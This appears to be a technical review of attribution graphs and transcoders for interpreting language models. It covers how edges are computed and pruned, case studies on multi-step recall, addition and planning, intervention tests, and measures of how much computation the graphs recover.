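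h(t) = A(s₁→t) + A(s₂→t) + A(s₃→t) + …

If the transcoder has learned offsets, they add a constant. Mazur and colleagues combine all such constants into one number for each target and keep it separate from the edges.

The following example has no offsets. Feature C has three incoming edges and a JumpReLU threshold of 1.0.

| Source | Calculation | Contribution to C |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A | strength 2 × path weight 0.5 | 1.0 |
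| Feature B | strength 1 × path weight 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Error node | error vector in place of a strength | 0.2 |
| Pre-activation of C | | 1.5 |

The pre-activation of 1.5 is above the threshold, so C is active with a strength of 1.5. Feature A contributes two thirds of the total, and about 13% comes from activity that the transcoder does not account for.

A researcher finds these numbers by running one backward pass from C's encoder vector and blocking the derivatives at the attention patterns, the normalization denominators and the MLP outputs. Blocking them at the MLP outputs excludes indirect effects through other features from the edge. One pass gives all the edges into C, so the compute needed for a full graph grows with the number of active features. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, contrast this with gradient-based methods for SAE features, which are fast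 but only approximate the effects.

### What the formula does not promise

The sum of 1.5 is exact on this prompt, but it does not determine what the original network would do after a change. Suppose a researcher lowers feature A from 2 to 0.8. In the local replacement model, the pre-activation of C becomes 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9, which is below the threshold, so C switches off. In the original network, the same change could also alter the normalization denominators and the attention patterns. The error of 0.2 might change too, since the researcher measured it before the intervention.

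Even within the local replacement model, the effects of a change add up exactly only while the same features stay active. Once C switches off, everything it contributed to later features disappears, and features that were off may switch on. Ameisen and colleagues compare the model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can differ from it elsewhere. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the graphs as hypotheses and test them with interventions in the original model.

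### Pruning the graph

The full graph is too large to read, so researchers keep only the parts that matter most for the output. Dunefsky and colleagues worked backwards from one feature, kept its strongest contributors, and repeated the procedure for each of those. This method can discard a feature early if it contributes only a little to each of many important features. Ameisen and colleagues instead rank every node by its total influence on the output, through paths of any length.

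They replace each edge weight with its absolute value and divide it by the sum of the absolute weights entering the same target. In the example, the shares of A, B and the error node in C are 0.67, 0.20 and 0.13. If C has a share of 0.5 in an output logit, A's influence on the logit through C is 0.67 × 0.5, or about 0.33. If A also has a direct edge to the logit with a share of 0.1, its total influence is about 0.43.

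A matrix N of all these shares gives every such total at once:

B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

I is the identity matrix, N contains the one-step paths, N² contains the two-step paths, and so on. If the graph includes several possible next tokens, the influence on each is weighted by its probability.

The procedure then ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the most influential ones until together they account for 80% of the total. It scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share by the influence of its target, then keeps the highest-scoring edges until they account for 98% of what is left. This usually cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500.

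The researchers chose these thresholds by hand, and other users choose differently. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) starts from the 4,096 most influential features and uses 80% for nodes and 95% for edges. The choice greatly changes what a reader sees. Ameisen and colleagues' graph for another acronym prompt had 236 nodes at a node threshold of 95%, 55 at 80% and 27 at 70%, and each smaller graph covered less of the computation.

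After pruning, a node's incoming edges no longer add up to its pre-activation. Without the error node, for example, the edges into C sum to 1.3 instead of 1.5. Because the ranking uses absolute values, edges of +1.0 and −1.0 into the same feature both count as important even though they cancel.

Researchers can also get smaller graphs by training the transcoder with a stronger sparsity penalty. The tests that Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath present suggest that it is best to combine this with pruning. The best results came from transcoders with about 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have, with pruning to remove the rest.

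### Grouping features into supernodes

A pruned graph often contains several features that do nearly the same job. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which a model completes an acronym with "DAG", and three features are active on the word "Digital". The features respond to the word in different cases and contexts, but for this prompt it matters only that the word begins with D, and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore combine them into one supernode. The boxes in their simplified diagrams are supernodes.

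People make these groups by hand. They may group features that are active on similar texts, promote similar words, or have similar edges, depending on the claim the diagram is meant to illustrate. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically by their decoder vectors or their connections, but no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed.

Grouping features into supernodes requires judgment. In a graph for a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, one supernode combines features for "Michael", for the full name, and for other celebrities. It also contains features that respond to both Jordan and unrelated things, including one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan". The researchers included such features if they shared some aspect relevant to the prompt, so the features in a supernode can be much more varied than its label implies.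 Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and supernodes before measuring the effects of interventions, to reduce the risk of fitting the groups to the results.

### Open tools and other kinds of model

Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, participants in a fellowship program at Anthropic, led the development of circuit-tracer, an open library that computes, prunes and displays these graphs and runs interventions. Hanna and colleagues report that it works on models with up to 14 billion parameters. The *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI now lists ready-made transcoders for larger models, including a CLT for GPT-OSS 20B and per-layer transcoders for Gemma-3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. People can also use the same method without programming on the website Neuronpedia, where users had made over 7,000 graphs by the time of the joint report by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath.

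Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) extended the method to models that work with images in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*. They trained a TopK transcoder for each of the 34 layers of Gemma-3-4B-it, which answers questions about pictures. The edge formula is the same, but features are harder to label when they are active on image tokens, which are vectors rather than words a person can read. The researchers therefore made heat maps of the parts of the picture that the model's image encoder attended to, and experts grouped the features by hand.

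Mazur and colleagues applied the method to FLUX.1[schnell], a diffusion model that turns random noise into an image over several steps. The inputs to its MLP sublayers change from step to step, so the researchers also gave each transcoder the step number. Without it, the transcoders for the text part of the model had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

Each of their graphs explains one feature at one layer, position and step. A typical graph for an image feature had about 10,000 nodes, mostly because the same features were active at many positions. Summing each feature's edges over all positions reduced this to about 1,000, but it can hide positive and negative contributions that cancel each other. The transcoders in their case studies covered only the first 16 of the model's 57 blocks. The researchers could see how an intervention changed the finished image,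 but their graphs do not show what the last 41 blocks did.

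## What have these graphs shown about which features drive which?

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so researchers need further evidence before they can draw conclusions about the original network. Suppose a graph has an edge from features for "Dallas" to features for "Texas", and another from the Texas features to features that promote the word "Austin". Someone could make three claims about it, from weakest to strongest:

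- The edge exists. In the local replacement model, the Dallas features raise the scores of the Texas features. The calculation alone establishes this.
- The effect is real. Changing the Dallas features in the original network changes the Texas features. Establishing this takes an intervention.
- The path explains the behavior. The network answers "Austin" because it first identifies the state as Texas. This takes evidence that changing the middle step changes the answer in the expected way, and that the path accounts for much of the answer.

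Ameisen and colleagues intervene in the original network using constrained patching. They change what a feature adds to the MLP outputs in a chosen range of layers, keep the attention patterns and the rest of those outputs at their original values, and let the later layers respond. Under these conditions, one feature's direct effect on another is linear, so the experiment is almost certain to confirm it. For example, if a graph contains a path from feature A to B to C to the answer, suppressing A will almost certainly lower B, so the informative result is whether C and the answer change too.

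### A question that takes two steps

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The model might work out the state and then its capital, or it might have memorized the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

In the graph, the Dallas features have edges to Texas features. Features for the word "capital" have edges to a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals in general. Both routes lead to a "say Austin" group. The researchers concluded that the model takes two steps but also uses a shortcut.

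They then suppressed one group of features at a time. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with something other than a capital.

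In the most informative test, the researchers took the California features from the same question about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones instead, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with other places, though features for places that are not US states sometimes had to be activated more strongly.

Suppressing the Texas features might make "Austin" less likely just by disrupting the model, but disruption alone would not produce "Sacramento". The swap to California features is therefore evidence that the answer depends on which state the model has represented. It does not show how much of the model's usual answer comes through the Texas features and how much through the shortcut.

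Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, repeated the swap on a much larger scale in Gemma-2-2B. They used one city from each of the 50 states, which gives 2,450 ordered pairs. For each pair, they suppressed the features for one state's question, amplified those for the other's, and checked whether the model named the other state's capital. It did so for 72.8% of pairs, compared with 0.7% when they used random features matched in number and in distribution over layers. They let attention respond to the change, so the result does not depend on freezing attention.

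These swaps are strong evidence that the features affect the answer, but weaker evidence that the model goes from city to state to capital. For each pair, the researchers could change the features for the city, the state, the capital, or any combination, and they counted the best result. If the default strength failed, they searched for one that worked. They gave the random features the same advantages, so the comparison is fair. But amplifying the "Austin" features can produce the answer without any step through Texas.

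The method worked less consistently on other two-step questions. Swaps succeeded for 78% of pairs when the question asked for the author of a book with a given character, 42% for the founder of the company behind a product, and 19% for the first name of a painter. With random features, the rates were 0%, 8% and 1%.

Other researchers have found the intermediate step in other graphs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the capital-city question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with neurons as the nodes, and *ADAG* (2026) describes the resulting circuit as very similar. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), an automatic procedure labeled the graphs of 100 such questions, half about US states and half about countries. In 97 graphs, it found a group of features for the intermediate state or country. People checked the other three and found such features in two. The step is therefore common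 in these graphs, but finding a labeled group does not test its effect on the answer.

### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. The graph has one path for the last digit of the answer and another for its rough size. In the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for adding two such numbers, which leads to features for sums ending in 5. In the rough-size path, features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers lead to features for a sum near 92. The two paths then combine to produce 95.

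The researchers call features such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" lookup table features, because they match a combination of inputs to a result. A simple argument shows why the model needs an intermediate step of this kind. Suppose a feature reads the two numbers directly, so that its pre-activation h is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. Then

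h(1 + 4) + h(2 + 3) = h(1 + 3) + h(2 + 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be above its threshold on both of the problems on the left. At least one of the problems on the right would then be above the threshold too, although their answers are 4 and 6. A single weighted sum followed by a threshold therefore cannot detect a sum of 5 in general.

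Interventions confirmed that the paths are largely separate. Suppressing the last-digit features of either number weakened the whole last-digit path and left most of the size path intact. Suppressing the approximate-size features did the reverse.

The effects on the answer were harder to predict. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98, with the tens digit unchanged and the last digit that 9 + 9 would give. When they suppressed the 9 instead, it answered 91, although adding 6 to itself in the same way would have given 92. Nothing in the graph explains why the model would replace a missing digit with a copy of the other one, and the researchers warn against reading much into such results.

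Lindsey and colleagues got a clearer result by swapping features. They found the same lookup feature active in a citation of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year 1995 from the volume number, 36. When they replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998, as expected. The evidence therefore shows that the lookup features affect the last digit. The graph explains broadly how the model divides the work of finding the last digit and the size of the answer, but not the exact answers it gives when part of the last-digit path is missing.

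The graph also contained information missing from the model's own explanation. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph for the answer 95 contained the same lookup and size features as before, with no sign of this procedure.

### Planning a word in advance

Lindsey and colleagues found evidence in poems that models can choose a word before they reach it. Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half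 of the poems they investigated, either because the model does not always plan or because the CLT lacks the right features.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen looked for planning in smaller open models. They say a model plans only if it has a feature that causes it to produce a particular word later on (forward planning) and leads it to choose earlier words that fit that word (backward planning). Being able to predict a future word from the model's activity is not enough, because the model might not use that information.

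One study tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The main task was to choose between "a" and "an" before a word the model had not yet written. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", because the next word is "accountant". All five models usually chose "a" when it was correct, but only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. The two smallest always chose "a".

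In a typical graph for the largest model, features for "accountant" have edges to features that promote "an". To be tested across the dataset, a feature had to be active on the last word of the prompt, and either promote the planned word or respond to it in at least half of its ten strongest examples.

They set these features to zero on prompts the model had answered correctly, and to five times their usual strength on prompts it had answered wrongly. When the correct article was "an", zeroing the features made it less likely and strengthening them made it much more likely. Both changes had almost no effect when the correct article was "a", probably because the models choose "a" by default. Zeroing random features occasionally did harm too, but strengthening them did not help.

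Hanna and Ameisen also tested a simpler explanation, that the "accountant" features promote "an" directly. They repeated the interventions while holding all the model's other features fixed. The effects became much weaker, and strengthening the planning features did harm as often as it helped, so these features work mostly by changing other features.

This is better evidence for a path than intervening on its starting point alone would provide. But the control held all the other features fixed, so it does not show that the effect runs specifically through the features for "an". The planning features carried only a modest share of the total influence in the graphs. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that much of the rest passes through features that detect the need for an article but don't help choose which one.

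The Qwen-3 models showed less evidence of planning in poetry. Hanna and Ameisen gave them the first lines of rhyming couplets, suppressed the features for the original rhyme, and activated those for a new one. The two largest models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. Without intervention, the largest model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time.

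To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from each second line and steered the model towards the new rhyme as it completed the line. The model was about as likely to produce that rhyme after the original words as after the words it had written under steering, so the steered words did not prepare for the rhyme any better. But in a minority of couplets, larger models had features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" in "in the night", which may be an early form of planning over short phrases.

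### An independent replication

Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues report that several groups reproduced many of the original findings, though some parts were missing or impossible to interpret.

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire chose a task for which a circuit was already known. GPT-2 small is given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and should continue with two digits greater than 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had found MLP neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones.

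Goodfire trained its own CLT, drew a graph for this one prompt, and selected the features with the strongest edges to the most likely answers. It then varied the starting year across about 100 prompts and computed how much each feature directly promoted each possible final year. As in the earlier study, some of the most influential features promoted larger numbers.

The details differed in several ways:

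- Some of the most influential features depended much less on the starting year than the neurons did. One could promote 62 even when the starting year was 90.
- Others covered only a narrow range. One contributed only when the starting year was between 6 and 14, and another only when it was 11.
- One feature promoted even numbers after odd starting years. It was also active just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".
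- One feature, ranked 14th of 137 by influence, worked in the wrong direction and promoted small numbers.

Part of the difference may come from how the features were selected. The 2023 study combined results from many prompts, while Goodfire selected features from a single graph, so some of them might matter little to the task in general. The measure of direct promotion was also designed for neurons and is calculated for each feature in isolation. Goodfire did not intervene on the features, so its results support the claim that the edges exist but do not test their effects in GPT-2.

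### Testing many edges at once

Case studies test a few chosen connections. Ameisen and colleagues ran a broader test on 20 prompts. They removed each feature in the graphs in turn, measured how much the features downstream of it changed, and compared these changes with the graph's estimate of how strongly each feature influences each later one through paths of any length.

The Spearman correlation between influence in the graph and effect in the experiment was 0.72, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Few pairs had a strong influence in the graph but no effect in the experiment, or the reverse. The graphs are therefore a fairly good guide to which effects will be large, so the claim that the effects are real has support beyond the chosen examples.

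The test compares only the sizes of effects, so it does not show whether the graph correctly identifies which features raise others and which lower them. It also includes some direct effects that the method is almost certain to confirm.

In a related test, the researchers measured how much removing each feature changed the model's predictions. A feature's total influence in the graph predicted the size of this change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's strength did. This suggests that the longer paths contain useful information, but it does not confirm any particular path.

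### What the interventions leave untested

Most interventions in the case studies of Ameisen and colleagues and Lindsey and colleagues change a whole supernode. If suppressing six features together lowers the answer's score, one of them may cause nearly all of the effect. Such an experiment supports the arrow between two boxes in the simplified diagram, but not each edge that the arrow combines. The researchers also mostly checked whether an effect had the expected direction, although the graph gives a number for every edge.

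The interventions are often unnaturally strong. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to a negative multiple of their original strength, rather than to zero, to change the answer. In the example where a model completes an acronym with "DAG", reversing the sign of the feature that promotes A as the second letter had only a minor effect, but setting it to −5 times its original strength had a clear effect. To make Claude 3.5 Haiku give a synonym of "small" instead of its opposite, Lindsey and colleagues had to set synonym features to six times the strength they had on a prompt that asked for a synonym.

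Ameisen and colleagues suspect that interventions need to be strong because the features capture only part of each mechanism, and the rest keeps working. A strong intervention can show that a group of features is able to control the answer. It is weaker evidence of how much the group contributed at its normal strength, because the network may respond differently to values it doesn't normally reach.

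The reported results also usually reflect the most favorable choice of layers rather than a typical one. Constrained patching requires a range of layers, and Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several ranges and reported the one with the largest effect. The test with the correlation of 0.72 avoids this problem because, for every feature, it used the range from that feature's own layer to two layers later.

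Finally, freezing the attention patterns makes the experiment match the graph's assumptions. If suppressing a feature would normally make the model attend to a different word, both the graph and the experiment omit that effect, so their agreement is not evidence about it. Birardi and Paulo's swaps are reassuring for the capital-city question, but other tasks may depend more on changes in attention.

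It is also hard to say how often the method works. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even for these they describe only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They present the examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as a measure of how common they are. Measuring that by hand would be slow, because an experienced researcher needs about two hours to read the graph of a single prompt, according to an estimate cited by Birardi and Paulo.

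## How much of the network's computation does a graph recover?

A graph can have accurate edges and still cover only a small part of what the network did on a prompt. Researchers measure this coverage in five main ways: the transcoder's reconstruction error, how often the replacement model chooses the same next token as the original, the graph's completeness score, its replacement score, and how well the model does a task when only the circuit runs. These measures can differ widely for the same features, and a change that improves one can make another worse.

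### Reconstruction error

Reconstruction error compares vectors at one place in the network. If y is the true output of an MLP sublayer, ŷ is the transcoder's reconstruction and ȳ is the average output over many tokens, a common version is

fraction of variance unexplained = Σ‖y − ŷ‖² / Σ‖y − ȳ‖²

where both sums run over the same tokens. A value of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and 1 means that the transcoder does no better than always giving the average. Explained variance is 1 minus this number.

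Ameisen and colleagues report average errors over all layers of about 11.5% for their largest CLT on the 18-layer model and 21.7% for their largest on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The error on Haiku was higher even though its CLT had three times as many features and more than twice as many active on each token.

The choice of formula affects how good a reconstruction looks. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) replaces both the MLP and the attention sublayers of a chess model with sparse networks. In every sublayer, the average length of the error was less than 30% of the average length of the true output. Explained variance was above 0.6, so up to 40% of the variance could be missing. The first measure compares plain lengths, while explained variance subtracts the average output and compares squared lengths. If the outputs share a large constant part, a network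 that reproduces little else scores well on the first measure but has low explained variance.

Neither formula accounts for how the rest of the network uses the vector. A small error in a direction that later layers depend on may change the answer more than a large error in a direction they hardly use.

### Running the replacement model

A more direct test is to run the replacement model without error corrections and check whether it makes the same predictions as the original. For the 18-layer model, the test used only prompts that the original had completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, and the best replacement model agreed with it on 50% of them. Agreement on ordinary text is probably higher, because this selection removed easy tokens.

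The test is strict because an error at any layer can corrupt the computation in every later layer. Agreement on half the prompts therefore doesn't mean the features capture half the computation. The test also gives no credit for near misses, such as when the correct token falls from first to second place. Many researchers instead use the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities the two models give to every possible next token. It is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

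### Completeness and replacement scores

The next two measures describe the graph of a single prompt. They use the influence matrix from the pruning procedure, B = (I − N)⁻¹ − I, whose entries give the total strength of all paths from one node to another.

Suppose that an output takes 0.8 of its input from feature F and 0.2 from an error node. F takes 0.75 of its input from a token and 0.25 from a second error node. The output's row of B then contains these influences from the starting points of the graph:

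| Starting point | Calculation | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Token, through F | 0.75 × 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Error node, through F | 0.25 × 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Error node, directly | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The influences add up to 1 because every path traced backwards ends at a token or an error node. The replacement score is the tokens' share, here 0.6. It is the fraction of paths, weighted by strength, that lead from the prompt to the output through features alone.

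To calculate completeness, the researcher takes each node with inputs and finds the share of its direct input that comes from features or tokens. The researcher then averages these shares, weighting each node by its influence on the output. The output has a weight of 1 and a share of 0.8, and F has a weight of 0.8 and a share of 0.75.

completeness = (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.78

Completeness is a more lenient score than replacement, and the difference grows with the length of the paths. If every node in a graph takes 22% of its input from error nodes, the graph's completeness is 0.78 however long the paths are. Its replacement score is 0.78² ≈ 0.61 if every path has two steps, and 0.78⁴ ≈ 0.37 if every path has four.

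Ameisen and colleagues compare graphs made with cross-layer transcoders and per-layer transcoders, giving scores for one example prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". Each graph used 10 million features.

| Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

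At each step, the two graphs account for almost the same share of the input, so most of the gap in the replacement score could come from the shorter paths in CLT graphs. These numbers describe a single prompt, but the averages over the researchers' larger set of prompts show the same pattern. Moving from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores most, while adding features brought large but diminishing gains. Part of the CLT's advantage may come from skipping steps that the original network takes, and neither score would detect this.

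Both scores count a feature as explained even if nobody can interpret it, so they should be read together with the number of nodes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) notes that using all of a model's neurons as nodes gives a replacement score of 1.0. Such a graph has no error nodes, but it is far too large to read.

Both scores also take the attention patterns as given, and the replacement score does not reflect how complex those patterns are. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares CLTs for ordinary GPT-2 and for a version retrained to have sparse attention. Replacement scores were above 0.8 for both models, but explaining 90% of the attribution through attention took about 16 times as many pairs of token positions in the ordinary model as in the sparse one.

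### Why an exact match is not evidence of recovery

The local replacement model reproduces every output of the original network on its prompt. It would do so with any transcoder, however bad, so the match does not show that the graph recovers all of the network's computation.

If an untrained transcoder outputs 0 where the MLP sublayer outputs 3.0, the researcher adds a correction of 3.0, and the corrected output still matches the sublayer's exactly. A graph made with a transcoder that always output zero would contain only tokens, error nodes and outputs.

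A feature's incoming edges sum to its pre-activation only because the error nodes are included, so the match doesn't show how much of the computation the graph recovers. That must be judged by how small the error nodes' share is, and checking that the graph has the right steps requires interventions.

### What remains after pruning

The scores so far describe full graphs, which are too large to read. To score a pruned graph, researchers count what they removed as error. In their joint report, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues from five AI organizations add each removed feature's output to the error node at the same layer and token position, then compute the replacement score as before.

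Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG", at four thresholds:

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 55 makes it much easier to read but lowers completeness by 0.17. Pruning can generally cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten while reducing completeness by only 20%.

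The simplified diagrams in their case studies contain even less of the computation. They leave out features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as those that recognize an addition prompt as a math problem. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score the diagrams for this reason, so there is no figure for how much they cover.

### Running only the circuit

Older work on circuits measures recovery by how well the model performs a task when researchers keep only the circuit's nodes, as in the faithfulness score of Marks and colleagues. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes a simpler measure, the absolute difference |F(C) − F(M)| between the circuit's performance F(C) and the full model's F(M). This difference should be small.

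"Completeness" has a different meaning in research on circuits. According to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), a circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses for a given behavior. Researchers test this by disabling random parts of the circuit and checking whether the circuit and the full model still behave alike. The result of this test is not comparable with an attribution graph's completeness score of 0.80.

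Adding nodes to a graph can lower its performance. Dunefsky and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes a range of years with a year later than the first. In layer 10, they kept the transcoder features whose strength varied most across the prompts, from one feature up to 100, and set the rest to zero. Performance dropped at one point as they added features, and they traced the drop to the 24th feature. A circuit without that feature would score better but describe less of what the transcoder does.

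The result also depends on how researchers remove the other nodes. Ameisen and colleagues cite work by Miller and colleagues, who found that seemingly minor details of the removal can greatly change faithfulness scores. A performance score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the removed nodes were set to zero, to an average or to their values on another prompt.

### When the measures disagree

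Reconstruction error and replacement score usually improve together. Shabalin, Piotrowski, Tigges and colleagues found this for transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B in their part of the joint report. Training to reduce reconstruction error therefore tends to improve the replacement score too, and it is much easier than training on the score directly. When Draye and colleagues tried to optimize the score directly, training became unstable and the results were noisy.

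Skip transcoders, which add a linear shortcut from the MLP sublayer's input to its output alongside the features, are an exception. On GPT-2, the shortcut lowered reconstruction error but did not raise the replacement score. Shabalin, Piotrowski, Tigges and colleagues suspect that it also passes on errors from earlier layers. The shortcut's output can improve the reconstruction, but only the part that comes from earlier features counts toward the replacement score.

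The measures also moved apart when the researchers finetuned a set of skip transcoders on GPT-2 to match the original model's predictions as well as its MLP outputs:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (lower is better) | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Variance unexplained (lower is better) | 0.226 | 0.23 |
| Replacement score (higher is better) | 0.723 | 0.705 |

The replacement model's predictions came much closer to those of the original model, but slightly less of the graph's influence ran through features. The researchers did not pursue the method further, though they suggest giving more weight to reconstruction might have helped.

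Shabalin and Piotrowski later found a larger disagreement between reconstruction error and KL divergence when they compared transcoders with neurons in Gemma 3 4B. They kept only the most active neurons on each token. Unexplained variance was at first above 1, which is worse than always giving the average output. They then trained a single matrix to adjust the output of the remaining neurons. With this correction, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders, although their reconstruction error was still much higher. Further additions to the correction reduced the reconstruction error without improving the KL divergence.

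Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture makes no difference to the model's behavior. The comparison may favor the neurons, since the researchers trained the matrix partly on KL divergence, while transcoders are usually trained on reconstruction error alone. The finetuning result on GPT-2 shows that transcoders can also improve a lot on KL divergence when trained on it. Still, the experiment shows that good predictions don't require a low reconstruction error.

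The replacement score gives a third ranking. With 10 to 100 active nodes per token, Google DeepMind's public Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than the neurons, but transcoders with the TopK rule did not.

### Recovery figures for newer models

Draye and colleagues report explained variance of about 0.7 to 0.8, a replacement score of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Their graph for 'The opposite of "large" is' had a replacement score of 0.77.

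These scores are higher than those of the "telephone" graph, even though more of the variance was unexplained than in the 18-layer model. The models and prompts differ, so the higher scores don't show that the newer CLTs are better. Both models are small, with roughly a billion parameters or fewer, and the higher reconstruction error on Haiku suggests that the computation of larger models may be harder to recover.

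*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) computes completeness and replacement scores for whole conversations. It compares ordinary SAEs, which describe one token at a time, with SAEs that average over a whole turn and with a nested design intended for attribution between turns. On 300 conversations, the nested SAE had the highest scores on both measures, although its reconstruction error on single tokens was slightly worse than the ordinary SAE's (0.167 against 0.162). Both scores rose with conversation length, so comparing scores between studies also requires knowing the length of the prompts.

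### An attempt to explain GPT-2 small with SAE circuits

A high score does not guarantee that a person can follow the explanation. David Udell and collaborators tested this more directly by trying to explain individual predictions of GPT-2 small, and reported a negative result in a LessWrong post.

They re-implemented the method of Marks and colleagues for a single prompt, keeping the features with the largest estimated effects at every sublayer and computing the edges between them. As a check, they confirmed that it recovered a pattern they had found earlier with a different method. On "Copyright (C", features for words beginning with C persisted from layer to layer.

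Udell reasoned that if a graph explains a prediction, its last features should explain it too. If they don't, earlier features can't make up for it. The researchers therefore looked at which tokens the most important feature promoted for each of five prompts.

| Prompt | Model's top token | What the top feature promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | ")" (82%) | Closing parentheses, forms of "be" |
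| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | "Jordan" (81%) | Various last names of people called Michael |
| Make America Great | "Again" (95%) | Capitalized transition words |
| To be or not to be, that is the | "question" (6%) | "Question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | "hello" (9%) | Code |

Udell counted only the parenthesis and "question" features as correctly predicting the model's top token. Even for these two, the graph did not explain why the feature was active. Of the three strongest upstream nodes for each, two had no clear meaning and the other was a feature for casual exclamations. That exclamation feature and one of the unclear nodes were among the top three for both features, although the prompts have little in common.

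The researchers think the problem is that each SAE approximates the model's activity at one place, and that such local approximations cannot be combined into a full explanation. They contrast their result with the CLT account of addition and conclude that features need to span several layers.

The replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37 are consistent with this diagnosis, but the experiment does not isolate the cause. The researchers tested only five prompts and did not run a CLT on them. CLTs also differ from SAEs in replacing the MLP computation, as per-layer transcoders do. The edges relied on rates of change at a single point, which can miss the effect of larger changes. The verdicts also depend on judgment. The "Michael" feature, for example, is at least relevant to "Jordan". The result is a counterexample to the idea that interpretable features automatically produce interpretable circuits,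 but it is weak evidence about which change would fix the problem.

### What the error nodes contain

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that reconstruction errors have a good deal of structure, so researchers can't ignore them as they could random noise. The study used public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B and about 247,000 activation vectors.

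They first tried to predict the error vector ε from the original activation x with a single matrix. This splits the error into two parts:

ε = linear error + nonlinear error

The linear error is the matrix's best prediction of the SAE's error, and the nonlinear error is the rest. Depending on the SAE, the matrix predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error. The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction. A weighted sum of the entries of x explained 70–95% of the variation in the error's squared length. Large SAEs tended to do badly on the same tokens as small ones.

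Some of the linear error probably comes from features that the dictionary has not learned. If x contains a feature with its own direction and the SAE has no entry for it, the missing part is roughly the projection of x onto that direction, which is a linear function of x. A larger dictionary could learn such a feature.

The nonlinear part of the error seems different from the linear part. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, it stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew, as long as the number of active features was fixed. In other layers it fell somewhat. Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features scored about five percentage points lower on an automatic test of interpretability.

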